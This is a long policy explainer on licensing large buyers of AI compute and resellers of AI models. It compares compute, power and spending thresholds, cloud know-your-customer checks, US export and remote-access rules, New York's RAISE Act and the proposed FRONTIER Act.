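# Licensing Large Compute Buyers and Resellers of AI Models

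## What it means to license a few firms instead of every user

Training and running the most capable AI models takes very large collections of specialized chips, which few companies can afford. Some proposals for governing AI would therefore require firms to get a license before they buy or rent very large amounts of computing power (*compute*), or before they give customers access to a model that another company developed. An authority could refuse the license, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Ordinary users, such as someone drafting a letter with a chatbot, would need no license and would probably never notice the rule.

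Governments already rely on private firms like this in other fields, such as aviation and banking, where passengers and depositors don't need licenses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and sometimes deny boarding, and banks, which must keep records, check who their customers are and act against illicit transfers.

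### From the chip maker to the user

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, illustrates who the parties are. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed it on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for them west of Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, according to Microsoft's May 2023 white paper *Governing AI*. Microsoft then sold access to GPT-4 to its own customers, who built applications on it for their users.

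The chain starts with the chip makers. Nvidia and AMD are the best known, and very few companies compete at the top of this market. At this stage, a regulator could see who bought chips, how many they bought, and where the chips went. Heim and colleagues mention a chip registry, in which firms would have to report every sale and transfer of the most advanced chips. But a seller's records end at delivery, so they don't show what the chips are later used to compute.

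The large buyers of compute probably number in the dozens rather than the hundreds. In 2024 Heim and colleagues named nine notable "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centers: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Apple, Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The other buyers include specialized clouds such as CoreWeave and AI developers that build their own sites. A regulator could ask these firms what computing hardware they own and where it is, as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 did for computing clusters above a set size.

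The buyer often runs the data center too, and either uses the chips itself or rents them out as a cloud provider. Some of this activity is visible from outside. The European Union requires data centers to report their energy performance, with a first deadline in September 2024, according to HWG LLP's *Energy Advisory*. Electricity figures show little more than that a site is busy. The cloud provider's own records show much more, because it bills by the chip-hour and knows how it has wired the chips together. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider can work out how much compute a customer used and can probably distinguish training a model from running one. It cannot tell which data the customer trained on, or whether they ran a particular safety test, without access to their code and data.

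Model developers are the next link. Only a handful work at the frontier, though there are many smaller ones. A regulator mostly sees what developers choose or are required to report, and Heim and colleagues warn that developers have a growing incentive to obscure the results.

A *model redistributor* is a firm that supplies a model it did not develop, by reselling access or by hosting the weights (the trained model's parameters). Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service is an example. Redistributors are the hardest firms in the chain to count, because anyone with enough servers can host a model whose developer has published the weights. They have records of their customers' accounts, payment details and usage volumes, and are often the last party that can cut a customer off.

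In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT alone had more than 500 million weekly users. To monitor what users do with AI models, a regulator would have to collect records on hundreds of millions of people.

Several of these links often sit inside one company or a close partnership. Google, for example, builds data centers for its own models. Heim and colleagues think such arrangements create an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports, because the compute provider and the model developer both profit from fast progress. They would apply the same duties to a firm's internal use of its chips.

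### Five instruments and one customer

Larkfield, an invented company, wants to rent several thousand chips from a cloud provider for three months, train a language model and sell access to it. Its order is above the threshold, the size at which a rule begins to apply. What happens next depends on which of five instruments the government has chosen, listed here from mildest to strictest.

Under *notification*, Larkfield tells an authority about a planned large training run, then starts it without waiting for an answer. The US Department of Commerce proposed a requirement of this kind in September 2024 for developers of powerful models and the firms that supply them with compute, as described in Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

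Under *registration*, Larkfield adds itself to a standing list, giving its name, a responsible contact and a description of what it does. The authority then knows whom to contact and whom to sue. It can fine Larkfield for staying off the list or for a false entry, but it cannot refuse to register Larkfield.

Cloud providers would carry out *customer checks*, which banks call know-your-customer or KYC. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what a provider might collect. Larkfield would hand over proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and of anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it, and a general description of what it would use the compute for. The provider would check this against government registries and sanctions lists, watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, and report Larkfield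 if it matched a "high-risk" profile. A US proposal of January 2024 would have required cloud providers to verify customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. In places it went further than banking practice. It covered customers' IP addresses and means of payment, which anti-money-laundering rules do not require banks to collect, according to Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*.

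Under a *license*, Larkfield must apply to the authority and get its approval before using the chips. The authority can refuse, require a secure facility or outside testing, or withdraw the license during the rental, in which case the cloud provider must cut Larkfield off. A government could instead license the cloud provider. Larkfield would then not have to apply, and the license would affect it only through the terms of its rental contract. The provider would risk its whole business if it served Larkfield carelessly.

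*Approval of each model* is required in addition to the firm's license. Once Larkfield is licensed and has trained a model, it must submit test results for that model and wait for approval before selling access. It must do the same for each successor. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, sketched a full version with real companies. Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would obtain another to train a model in one of them, then apply for a third to release the finished model.

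In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) distinguished registration from licensing. They proposed national registries in which developers would enter each frontier model before public release, with its size, the compute used to develop it, its security measures and its test results. They left out licensing, which determines who may engage in an activity at all, because they thought safety evaluations and laboratory security were too immature to support such decisions. In their view, licensing would have slowed releases to enforce standards whose effects were poorly understood. They left it open as a separate, later step that a registry could help prepare for.

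Registration and licensing are more alike than they seem. McKernon and colleagues would fine developers a percentage of annual turnover for failing to register, and would also require firms that use a frontier model to verify that it is on the registry. An unregistered model would therefore lose its customers, much as an unlicensed one would. But a licensing authority can refuse a model it considers too dangerous, whereas the keeper of a registry must list any model whose entry is complete and truthful. Some laws combine registration and licensing. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies to register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year, and to get special authorization for substances of high concern.

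### Where the idea came from

The licensing proposal became widely known in May 2023, when Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Business Insider reported that he wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities". The license would depend on what a model could do, and not yet on the purchase of chips. In the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Lindsey Graham compares AI with nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license, and Altman agrees that AI tools should need one too. IBM's witness opposed a new agency and said of licenses only "some of them, potentially, yes". GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported that Altman also wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train and deploy the largest models, including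 his own.

Microsoft supplied that step within about a week. Its white paper endorsed licenses for highly capable models and argued that enforcing them would require licensing data center operators too, with conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and perhaps compliance with export controls. Microsoft was one of the companies best placed to meet such conditions.

Egan and Heim started from a different problem. US export controls restricted the shipment of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in someone else's data center, a practice known as remote access. They advised against a blanket ban. An exported chip can't be recalled, they reasoned, but a cloud provider can measure a customer's use and stop it at any time, so it made more sense to have providers identify their largest customers. Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to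 disclose AI customers* described a similar plan that the White House was considering, which would give American officials early warning if, say, a company in the Middle East began building a powerful model on Amazon's cloud. Executive Order 14110 adopted part of this approach, but only for foreign customers.

In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed a larger role for compute providers, which would secure models, keep records, verify customers' activities and in some cases cut them off. Heim and colleagues are tentative about licensing the providers themselves, though people sometimes cite the paper as the proposal to do so. After a long discussion of spot checks and reporting, they add that there "may also be a role" for such licenses, similar to those held by operators of critical infrastructure.

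When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. In 2026, the United States has a voluntary review for new models. Officials may get access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, under a framework that the White House does not plan to publish, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). OpenAI took part with its Astra model ("of course we did it", Altman said). Altman had earlier said that the company made "many changes" during talks with officials before the wide release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). The review broadly resembles approval of each model, but developers have no legal duty to submit one. Congress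 has still not passed the basic framework that Altman said he expected in 2023.

### The argument in five premises

The case for licensing a few large firms, rather than everyone or nobody, rests on five claims:

1. A few firms account for most of the risky activity.
2. Overseeing few firms costs less than overseeing many.
3. An authority can credibly threaten those few firms with penalties.
4. Those firms can control what happens downstream of them.
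5. The activity will not simply move to firms that the license does not cover.

Egan and Heim thought in 2023 that a threshold at the level of GPT-4 would cover only a handful of models. They also conceded that some specialized models, including ones that raise concerns about biochemical weapons, need little compute and would fall below it. Because leading models keep using more compute, a fixed threshold covers more developers every year.

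Licensing a few firms should cost less than compliance with financial-crime rules does in banking, because far fewer compute providers can support frontier AI than there are banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on this compliance in 2022. The federal unit that enforces many of these rules had $229 million in the 2024 budget, so nearly all of the expense falls on the institutions.

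Banking history also suggests that the threat of penalties works only if regulators act on it. US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and banks largely ignored those duties. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. A government might not be willing to penalize an AI company on which much of the economy depends.

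A firm's control over downstream users depends on its place in the supply chain. A cloud provider can ration or stop a customer's compute with existing technology. That makes it a potential *gatekeeper*, a firm that can prevent someone else's misconduct by refusing to serve them. It loses that control once the model can be run outside its data centers. Meta, for instance, has published the weights of its Llama models, and anyone can download and modify them.

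Heim and colleagues, who favor oversight through the cloud, acknowledge that if one country acts alone, customers and providers may move to places with laxer rules. They expect malicious actors and high-risk projects to be among those that move.

The argument can be weak even if each of these claims is mostly true. Leaving aside the claim about cost, suppose the few firms account for 90% of the risky activity, obey the license in 90% of cases, control 90% of what happens downstream, and keep 90% of the activity from moving away. If these four shares are independent, the license reaches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of the risk. If each share is 70%, it reaches about 24%.

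## Who counts as a large compute purchaser

Whether a licensing rule covers the few firms it is meant for depends first on how it measures size. Larkfield, the invented company, would be a large buyer by only some measures if it rented 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months. A US export rule of November 2026 applies even to foreign data centers that give Chinese companies less than a fifth of that computing power. But in three months Larkfield could complete a training run of only about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in New York's new AI law. Its chips would draw about 6 megawatts of electricity, and it would pay $17 million in rent at $2 per chip-hour.

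### Measuring the hardware

The simplest measure is the number of chips. A seller knows how many it delivered, and an inspector can count them. But chips differ a lot in computing power, so a limit of 1,000 chips allows several times more of it whenever buyers move to a newer generation.

US export rules therefore use *total processing performance*, or TPP, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains as follows:

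TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula multiplies by 2 because this counts as two operations. An H100 can do about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,824. The formula includes bit length because chips can work faster on less precise numbers. A chip that does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers gets the same score.

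The rules apply this measure to single chips and to groups of them. A data center chip comes under control at a TPP of 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), so one H100 is over the line three times. For groups, two thresholds matter here:

- The rule of November 2026 has a threshold of 12 million TPP. Dividing by 15,824 gives about 758 H100s, close to the figure of 750 that The Vanguard USA (2026) reported.
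- The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced and has now rescinded, had an exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP. That is 1,700 H100s.

The 2026 threshold and the 2025 exception measure different things. The 2026 threshold counts the computing access that a foreign data center provides to companies based in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China. According to Mondaq (2025), the 2025 exception counted chips shipped to one recipient in a calendar year. A recipient could therefore have acquired 5,100 H100s without a license by taking 1,700 a year for three years. Under the 2026 rule, a data center that gives those companies access to 800 H100s is over the threshold for as long as it does so.

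TPP accounts for improvements in chips, but a fixed TPP threshold still becomes outdated because newer chips reach it with less equipment. National Law Review calculates that 12 million TPP takes 760 H100s (95 eight-chip servers), 334 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, or 223 B300s, which fit in four racks. If nobody raises the threshold, it will cover smaller and smaller customers.

TPP also leaves out memory, the speed of the connections between chips, and how long the chips run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, adds a separate memory test. It would cover any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s, which fit in two servers, in either computing capacity or memory.

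*Cluster speed* is the number of operations per second that a set of connected chips can perform. It shows better than a chip count whether someone could train a large model quickly, because chips in unconnected machines are of little use for that. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second, counting only chips in one data center with fast network links. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed on 16-bit numbers, but the order did not specify a bit length, and about 50,000 reach it on 8-bit numbers.

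Electric power is the easiest measure to check from outside. In guidance issued in May 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can run roughly 7,000 chips, or nine times the 2026 threshold. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their power use as well as their chip imports. However, power figures do not distinguish AI from other computing. A power threshold also loosens over time, while a TPP threshold tightens. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a buyer can get more computing power each year while staying below 10 megawatts.

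### Measuring the training run

Most AI safety laws count the operations used to train a model, not the chips a customer buys, and they usually set the threshold at 10^26 operations. At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to reach that number. The export threshold therefore covers customers who are nowhere near able to train a model large enough to fall under the safety laws.

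The great advantage of using total training compute is that it doesn't matter where the chips are, who owns them or how fast they run. But the total is only a proxy for what a model can do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the best-known criticism. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better largely because it spent more computing power on "thinking" before it answered. Its small version, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

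The operations are also hard to count. Developers use models to generate training data, and it is unclear whether that compute belongs in the total. Training runs fail and restart from a saved copy, so some work happens twice. If a model keeps learning after its release, all the compute used to run it might count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions can be answered, but they worry that each has several reasonable answers, that different states will choose different ones, and that developers will prefer whichever keeps them below the threshold. New York's law settles part of this by including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications in the total.

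A fixed training threshold covers more developers every year, including ones whose models are no longer near the frontier. It also misses more models as capable as those it was meant to cover, because better algorithms let developers build them with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2028 by one that took a quarter as many, and the law would not apply to the newer model.

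### Measuring money

Annual revenue is easy to establish from company accounts, and a revenue test exempts small companies. But revenue is a poor measure of a company's AI activity. A retailer with huge sales meets the threshold, while a laboratory funded by investors may have no sales. Revenue tests are therefore usually combined with a compute test. They can also be slow to cover a fast-growing company. New York uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that first earned $500 million in 2027 would not count as large until 2028.

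Spending on AI is closer to the activity a license would regulate. It includes the laboratory without sales, but it depends on accounting and prices. A company that builds its own data centers and one that rents may record very different costs for the same work. California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of compute. At 40% of peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours. The bill would have covered that training run at $2 an hour, when it costs $140 million, but not at $1 an hour, when it costs $70 million. The legislature had added the cost test partly because critics warned that falling prices would bring in ordinary models.

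The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, uses all three measures. A developer must first have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It is "very large" if revenue was more than $5 billion and spending was at least $10 billion. The low revenue threshold for "large" means the bill covers developers that spend heavily but sell little, though not a laboratory that sells nothing.

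The bill would also require an official to review these thresholds at least every two years, taking into account inflation, the cost of training and the efficiency of chips and algorithms. The official could raise the thresholds to avoid covering too many purchasers as computing gets cheaper, but could not lower them if dangerous models came to need less compute.

### The thresholds side by side

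| Rule or proposal | Size test | Roughly whom it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence treaty (2025) | Cluster with more than the capacity or memory of 16 H100s | Probably thousands of organizations |
| US export rule (in force since November 2026) | Foreign data center giving covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, about 758 H100s | No published count |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025, never enforced, rescinded) | Shipments to one recipient above 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, fell outside the small-order exception | No published count |
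| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | Training run above 10^26 operations, or cluster of 10^20 operations per second at one site | About 5 to 30 developers by the end of 2028, had it survived |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Training run above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | The same developers or fewer |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Training run above 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Five to ten US firms at most in the upper group, plus some foreign ones |
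| FRONTIER Act (House bill, 2026) | Training run above 10^26 operations; extra duties at $1 billion and $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months, with revenue tests | Five to ten US firms at most, fewer in the top group |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text (2025) | More than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI | Five to ten US firms |

The estimate of 5 to 30 developers is based on a forecast of the number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected the total stock of AI compute and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Its 90% confidence interval is 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. If each developer has trained five to ten models above 10^26 by then, there will be about 5 to 30 developers. The same assumption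 gives 10 to 60 developers at 10^25. The true numbers may be larger, because the underlying database leaves out some models. The forecast number of models above a fixed threshold also grows by more each year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten US companies producing frontier systems in 2025. Their count is only a rough guide to how many firms pass the money tests, because nobody has published a list of those that do, though New York will soon have one.

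Treaty proposals differ even more than national laws do. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight of them and found that only four set a compute threshold. Three of those four would license or monitor clusters above a set size: 16 H100s, 10^17 operations per second (about 100 H100s) and 10^18 (about 1,000). These proposals aim to prevent dangerous training anywhere in the world, so they must cover buyers that a law about the leading companies can ignore. They also lose much of the advantage of regulating a concentrated market, because an authority would have to keep track of university departments and small businesses.

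### New York's register

Under the RAISE Act, New York has set up one of the first government registers of large AI developers. An earlier version of the act defined a large developer by its compute. According to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended law covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and that have, together with their affiliates, annual revenue above $500 million. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that the state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among them.

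A developer registers by filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's names and addresses and three contact people. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the list includes only owners of 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes or a model gets a new owner. They also share the office's running costs among themselves.

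The law creates a registration requirement, though its wording resembles that of a license. Under *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current statement and payment of its share, but the office has no ground for refusing a complete and truthful statement. The penalty for not filing, after notice and a hearing, is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The office must also publish the list of registered developers, which may matter more than the fine because customers and journalists will be able to see who is missing.

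Smaller companies that train models above 10^26 operations don't have to register, but they must publish basic information about each model and report serious incidents. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) points out that buying an ordinary AI application does not make a business a developer under the law.

### Regulating firms instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and have the law cover the company itself. In their sample text, the law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer this as an illustration and leave open what a covered company would have to do. It might only have to disclose its riskiest activities, or it might be supervised much as a nuclear plant is.

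Their case rests partly on the trouble with counting training compute. They also argue that a rule applied model by model would miss dangers that don't come from any particular model. A company might guard its algorithms so badly that a foreign government steals them, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each well below a training threshold, and get a system more dangerous than one large model.

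Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. Regulators can approve drugs individually because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as companies because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its procedures fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing their systems after release and new attacks keep appearing. Supervising the company also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The company would report regularly on whatever it was training, storing or running.

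They answer two objections. The first is that companies could divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few developers at the frontier such attempts would be obvious. New York has taken some precautions of this kind by counting affiliates' revenue and defining a "person" to include a group acting in concert.

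The second objection worries Ball and Ramakrishnan more. Dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose developers spend far less than $1 billion. They accept that their approach would then be inadequate, though still necessary for the leading firms, and say they have no very good answer for the rest. An earlier text of the RAISE Act tried to address part of this problem. It covered models trained on a frontier model's output if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final text does not include this provision.

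A spending test is also hard to use for licensing compute purchases, because a cloud provider doesn't know a customer's total research budget, let alone whether the customer "plans to" spend $1 billion this year. The test works for a regulator who can demand a company's accounts. A provider needs a number from its own records, or an official list of companies to check before a sale. New York's public list could be used this way, although the state did not design it for that. So the company test seems better suited to deciding who owes continuing duties, and a hardware test to deciding which sales need attention.

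New York and the FRONTIER Act in effect combine two tests. Training one sufficiently large model brings a developer under the law, and the developer's revenue or spending then determines how much it has to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this mixture as a sensible intermediate step.

### Hard cases

Suppose Larkfield can't find 4,000 available chips in one place and rents them from three cloud providers. Under a law that counts training operations, the total stays the same because Larkfield has to add it up itself. But each provider sees only its own share. If providers apply a threshold separately, Larkfield may fall below it with all three without trying to avoid it. Deliberate splitting is a further problem. To get the right total, either Larkfield must report it or an authority must combine the providers' records.

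The export rule of November 2026 adds up what covered companies receive at one data center, or across several linked ones, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Three Chinese companies that each rent 300 H100s in the same building would together put the data center over the threshold, though none of them is a large buyer. The rule does not add up one company's rentals in unconnected data centers. It therefore identifies large suppliers to certain countries rather than large buyers. It also doesn't cover a Chinese company renting thousands of chips in Virginia, because chips in an American data center have not been exported.

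Data centers count as "linked" if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", and a purely digital connection is enough, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Large cloud providers routinely move work and copy data between sites, so a provider's whole foreign network could count as one data center under a broad reading. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether BIS might count those sites together, and names the counting method as a key issue for public comment.

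The definition works better for a developer that trains one model across many sites, since sites pooled for a single run fit the description of a unified whole fairly well. Executive Order 14110's cluster test would have missed them, because it counted only chips in a single data center. Its separate test of 10^26 operations would have covered the finished run, but only if the developer had counted the operations and reported them.

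BIS also uses a test of relative size. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS reads an older control as applying when a covered company is the main remote user of a data center, with more than half of the data center's total compute. A customer with 60 of 100 chips meets this test, while one with 40,000 of 100,000 does not. The newer threshold covers the second customer, so the two tests together leave a smaller gap than either would alone.

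A company may buy computing power on another company's behalf. For example, a company in Singapore might rent chips to train a model for a company in China. BIS's explanation of the new rule extends it to this case, and also to a customer that only provides models to a covered company. That makes the measurement harder, since the data center must know what its customers do for their own customers. A data center that was below the threshold when it bought its chips may also go over it later by taking on a new client.

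Finally, a company may buy an enormous amount of computing power just to run models that others have trained. Because it hasn't trained any models itself, it is not a developer under the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act, however much it spends. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, which counts research and development, would also miss this company. Yet they argue that a model becomes more capable when given more computing power to think, and that many small models working together may be dangerous. A chip or TPP threshold covers this buyer because it applies regardless of how the chips are used.

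Because the rule is so simple, it also catches harmless uses. BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems" such as those that online shops use to suggest products. The exception applies only if the computing access is exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting things to users and the exporter reports the arrangement. A system that also writes the product descriptions does not qualify.

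## How a license for compute buyers works

The US export license is the closest thing in force to a license for large compute buyers. It covers advanced chips sent abroad and, since November 2026, some of what foreign data centers do with them. BIS issues these licenses and handles chip orders much as it does orders for machine tools. The seller usually applies, naming the product, the quantity, the buyer, anyone else involved and the intended use. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application and object. BIS then refuses it, approves it, or approves it with conditions, such as a limit on who may use the equipment. A license normally lasts four years, and BIS can suspend or revoke it without notice.

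An applicant's chances depend largely on the review policy that the regulations set for its kind of transaction. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, BIS is expected to refuse, and the applicant has to persuade it otherwise. Case-by-case review carries no presumption, so officials have the most discretion and applicants have the hardest time predicting the outcome. Since January 2025, US rules on AI chips have used all three.

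### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, came closest to licensing large operators as companies. It was meant to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). It required a license to export the most advanced chips to any country, then relaxed that requirement by different amounts for three groups of countries.

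Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could use an exception and mostly avoid applying for a license. BIS would continue to presume denial for China and the other arms-embargoed countries. Every other country, including Poland and Brazil, could receive chips totaling 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval until a country had used up its allowance, and would then refuse further applications.

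A company that wanted to build large data centers in the capped countries could apply to become a *validated end user*. It would then receive chips under one standing authorization, and its suppliers would not need a license for each shipment. An interagency committee would decide who qualified and could withdraw the status. There were two kinds:

- *Universal* status was for companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. It let them build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, and their chips did not count toward the national caps. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.
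- *National* status was open to companies from the capped countries as well. They had to obtain it country by country, and each company's allowance in a country would have risen to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

Suppose an American cloud company with universal status owned a million H100s. It would have had to keep 500,000 at home and could have put up to 250,000 in capped countries, including up to 70,000 in a single country such as Brazil. That is more than Brazil's whole national cap. A company with 100,000 chips could have put only 7,000 there. The location limits kept most computing power in friendly countries, but because they were percentages, they let the largest operators expand the most abroad.

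Validated end users also had to meet baseline security standards, some of which would have applied only from January 2026, according to JD Supra (2025). None of this was tried. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace it. The regulation itself formally remained in place for another 18 months. According to Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office to determine whether the press release was itself a rule.

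The announcement also confused companies about older controls. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to send advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even in other countries. BIS responded on May 31, 2026, with guidance confirming that this requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026).

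BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The rescission removed the country groups, the caps, a control on exporting model weights, and both kinds of data center status, but an older, more general program for validated end users remains, according to National Law Review (2026).

### The remote-access rule

The same document that ended the Diffusion Rule created a narrower license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, took effect on November 19, 2026, the day it was published, with public comments to follow. It applies to computing power that foreign data centers supply to *covered companies*, those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The rule requires a license in four situations.

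| Situation | Who needs the license | By when |
|---|---|---|
| A seller knows that chips are going to a foreign data center that gives covered companies more than 12 million TPP of access, or will do so | The seller | Before shipping |
| A foreign data center that already has its chips starts giving covered companies that much access | The owner, operator or other party making the change | Before the change |
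| A foreign data center was already giving covered companies "significant" access before the rule took effect | The data center | February 17, 2027 |
| Chips are going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use | The seller or other party making the transfer, unless the recipient is US-headquartered | Before shipping |

A seller with an order from a data center in Spain should find out before shipping how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls them. If the data center refuses to answer or doesn't know, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt or get a license. If it ships without a license, it must tell the data center in writing that a later change of use could require one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases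 New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Because the rule also counts computing power used on a covered company's behalf, the data center operator must ask its customers about their own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to this information. The firm also thinks the rule leaves open whether an operator must add together the access it gives to unrelated covered customers. WilmerHale reads the rule as requiring this.

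BIS reviews applications case by case, and none of the usual license exceptions apply. BIS can also tell a company in writing that particular shipments need a license, which lets it deal with a suspicious buyer without changing the rule. Data centers run by American companies abroad get no special treatment under this control.

#### The deadline for existing data centers

Data centers that were already serving covered companies have 90 days to get a license, even for contracts signed earlier. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that they must hold the license by February 17, 2027, so an application still under review is not enough. Under BIS's ordinary procedures, the government has up to 90 days to resolve an application or send it to the president, and it can pause that period to ask for more information. A data center could therefore apply on the first day, meet every request and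 still miss the deadline.

The stated consequence of missing it is that the data center will "face future export restrictions". This gives BIS leverage even over a foreign operator with no American assets, because the operator will eventually want newer chips. The threat is weaker against an operator that plans to run its current chips until they wear out.

The provision applies to data centers that provide a "significant volume" of computing power but does not define the phrase. Most law firms read it as the 12 million TPP threshold. WilmerHale adds that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licenses would lift.

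#### Five countries and a monthly report

The license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil depends on where the chips go and has no threshold for computing power, so a Thai university could need one to order a single server with covered chips. BIS sees an unacceptable risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to prohibited users. When it reviews an application, it considers the effect on US security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's export controls, and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export rules.

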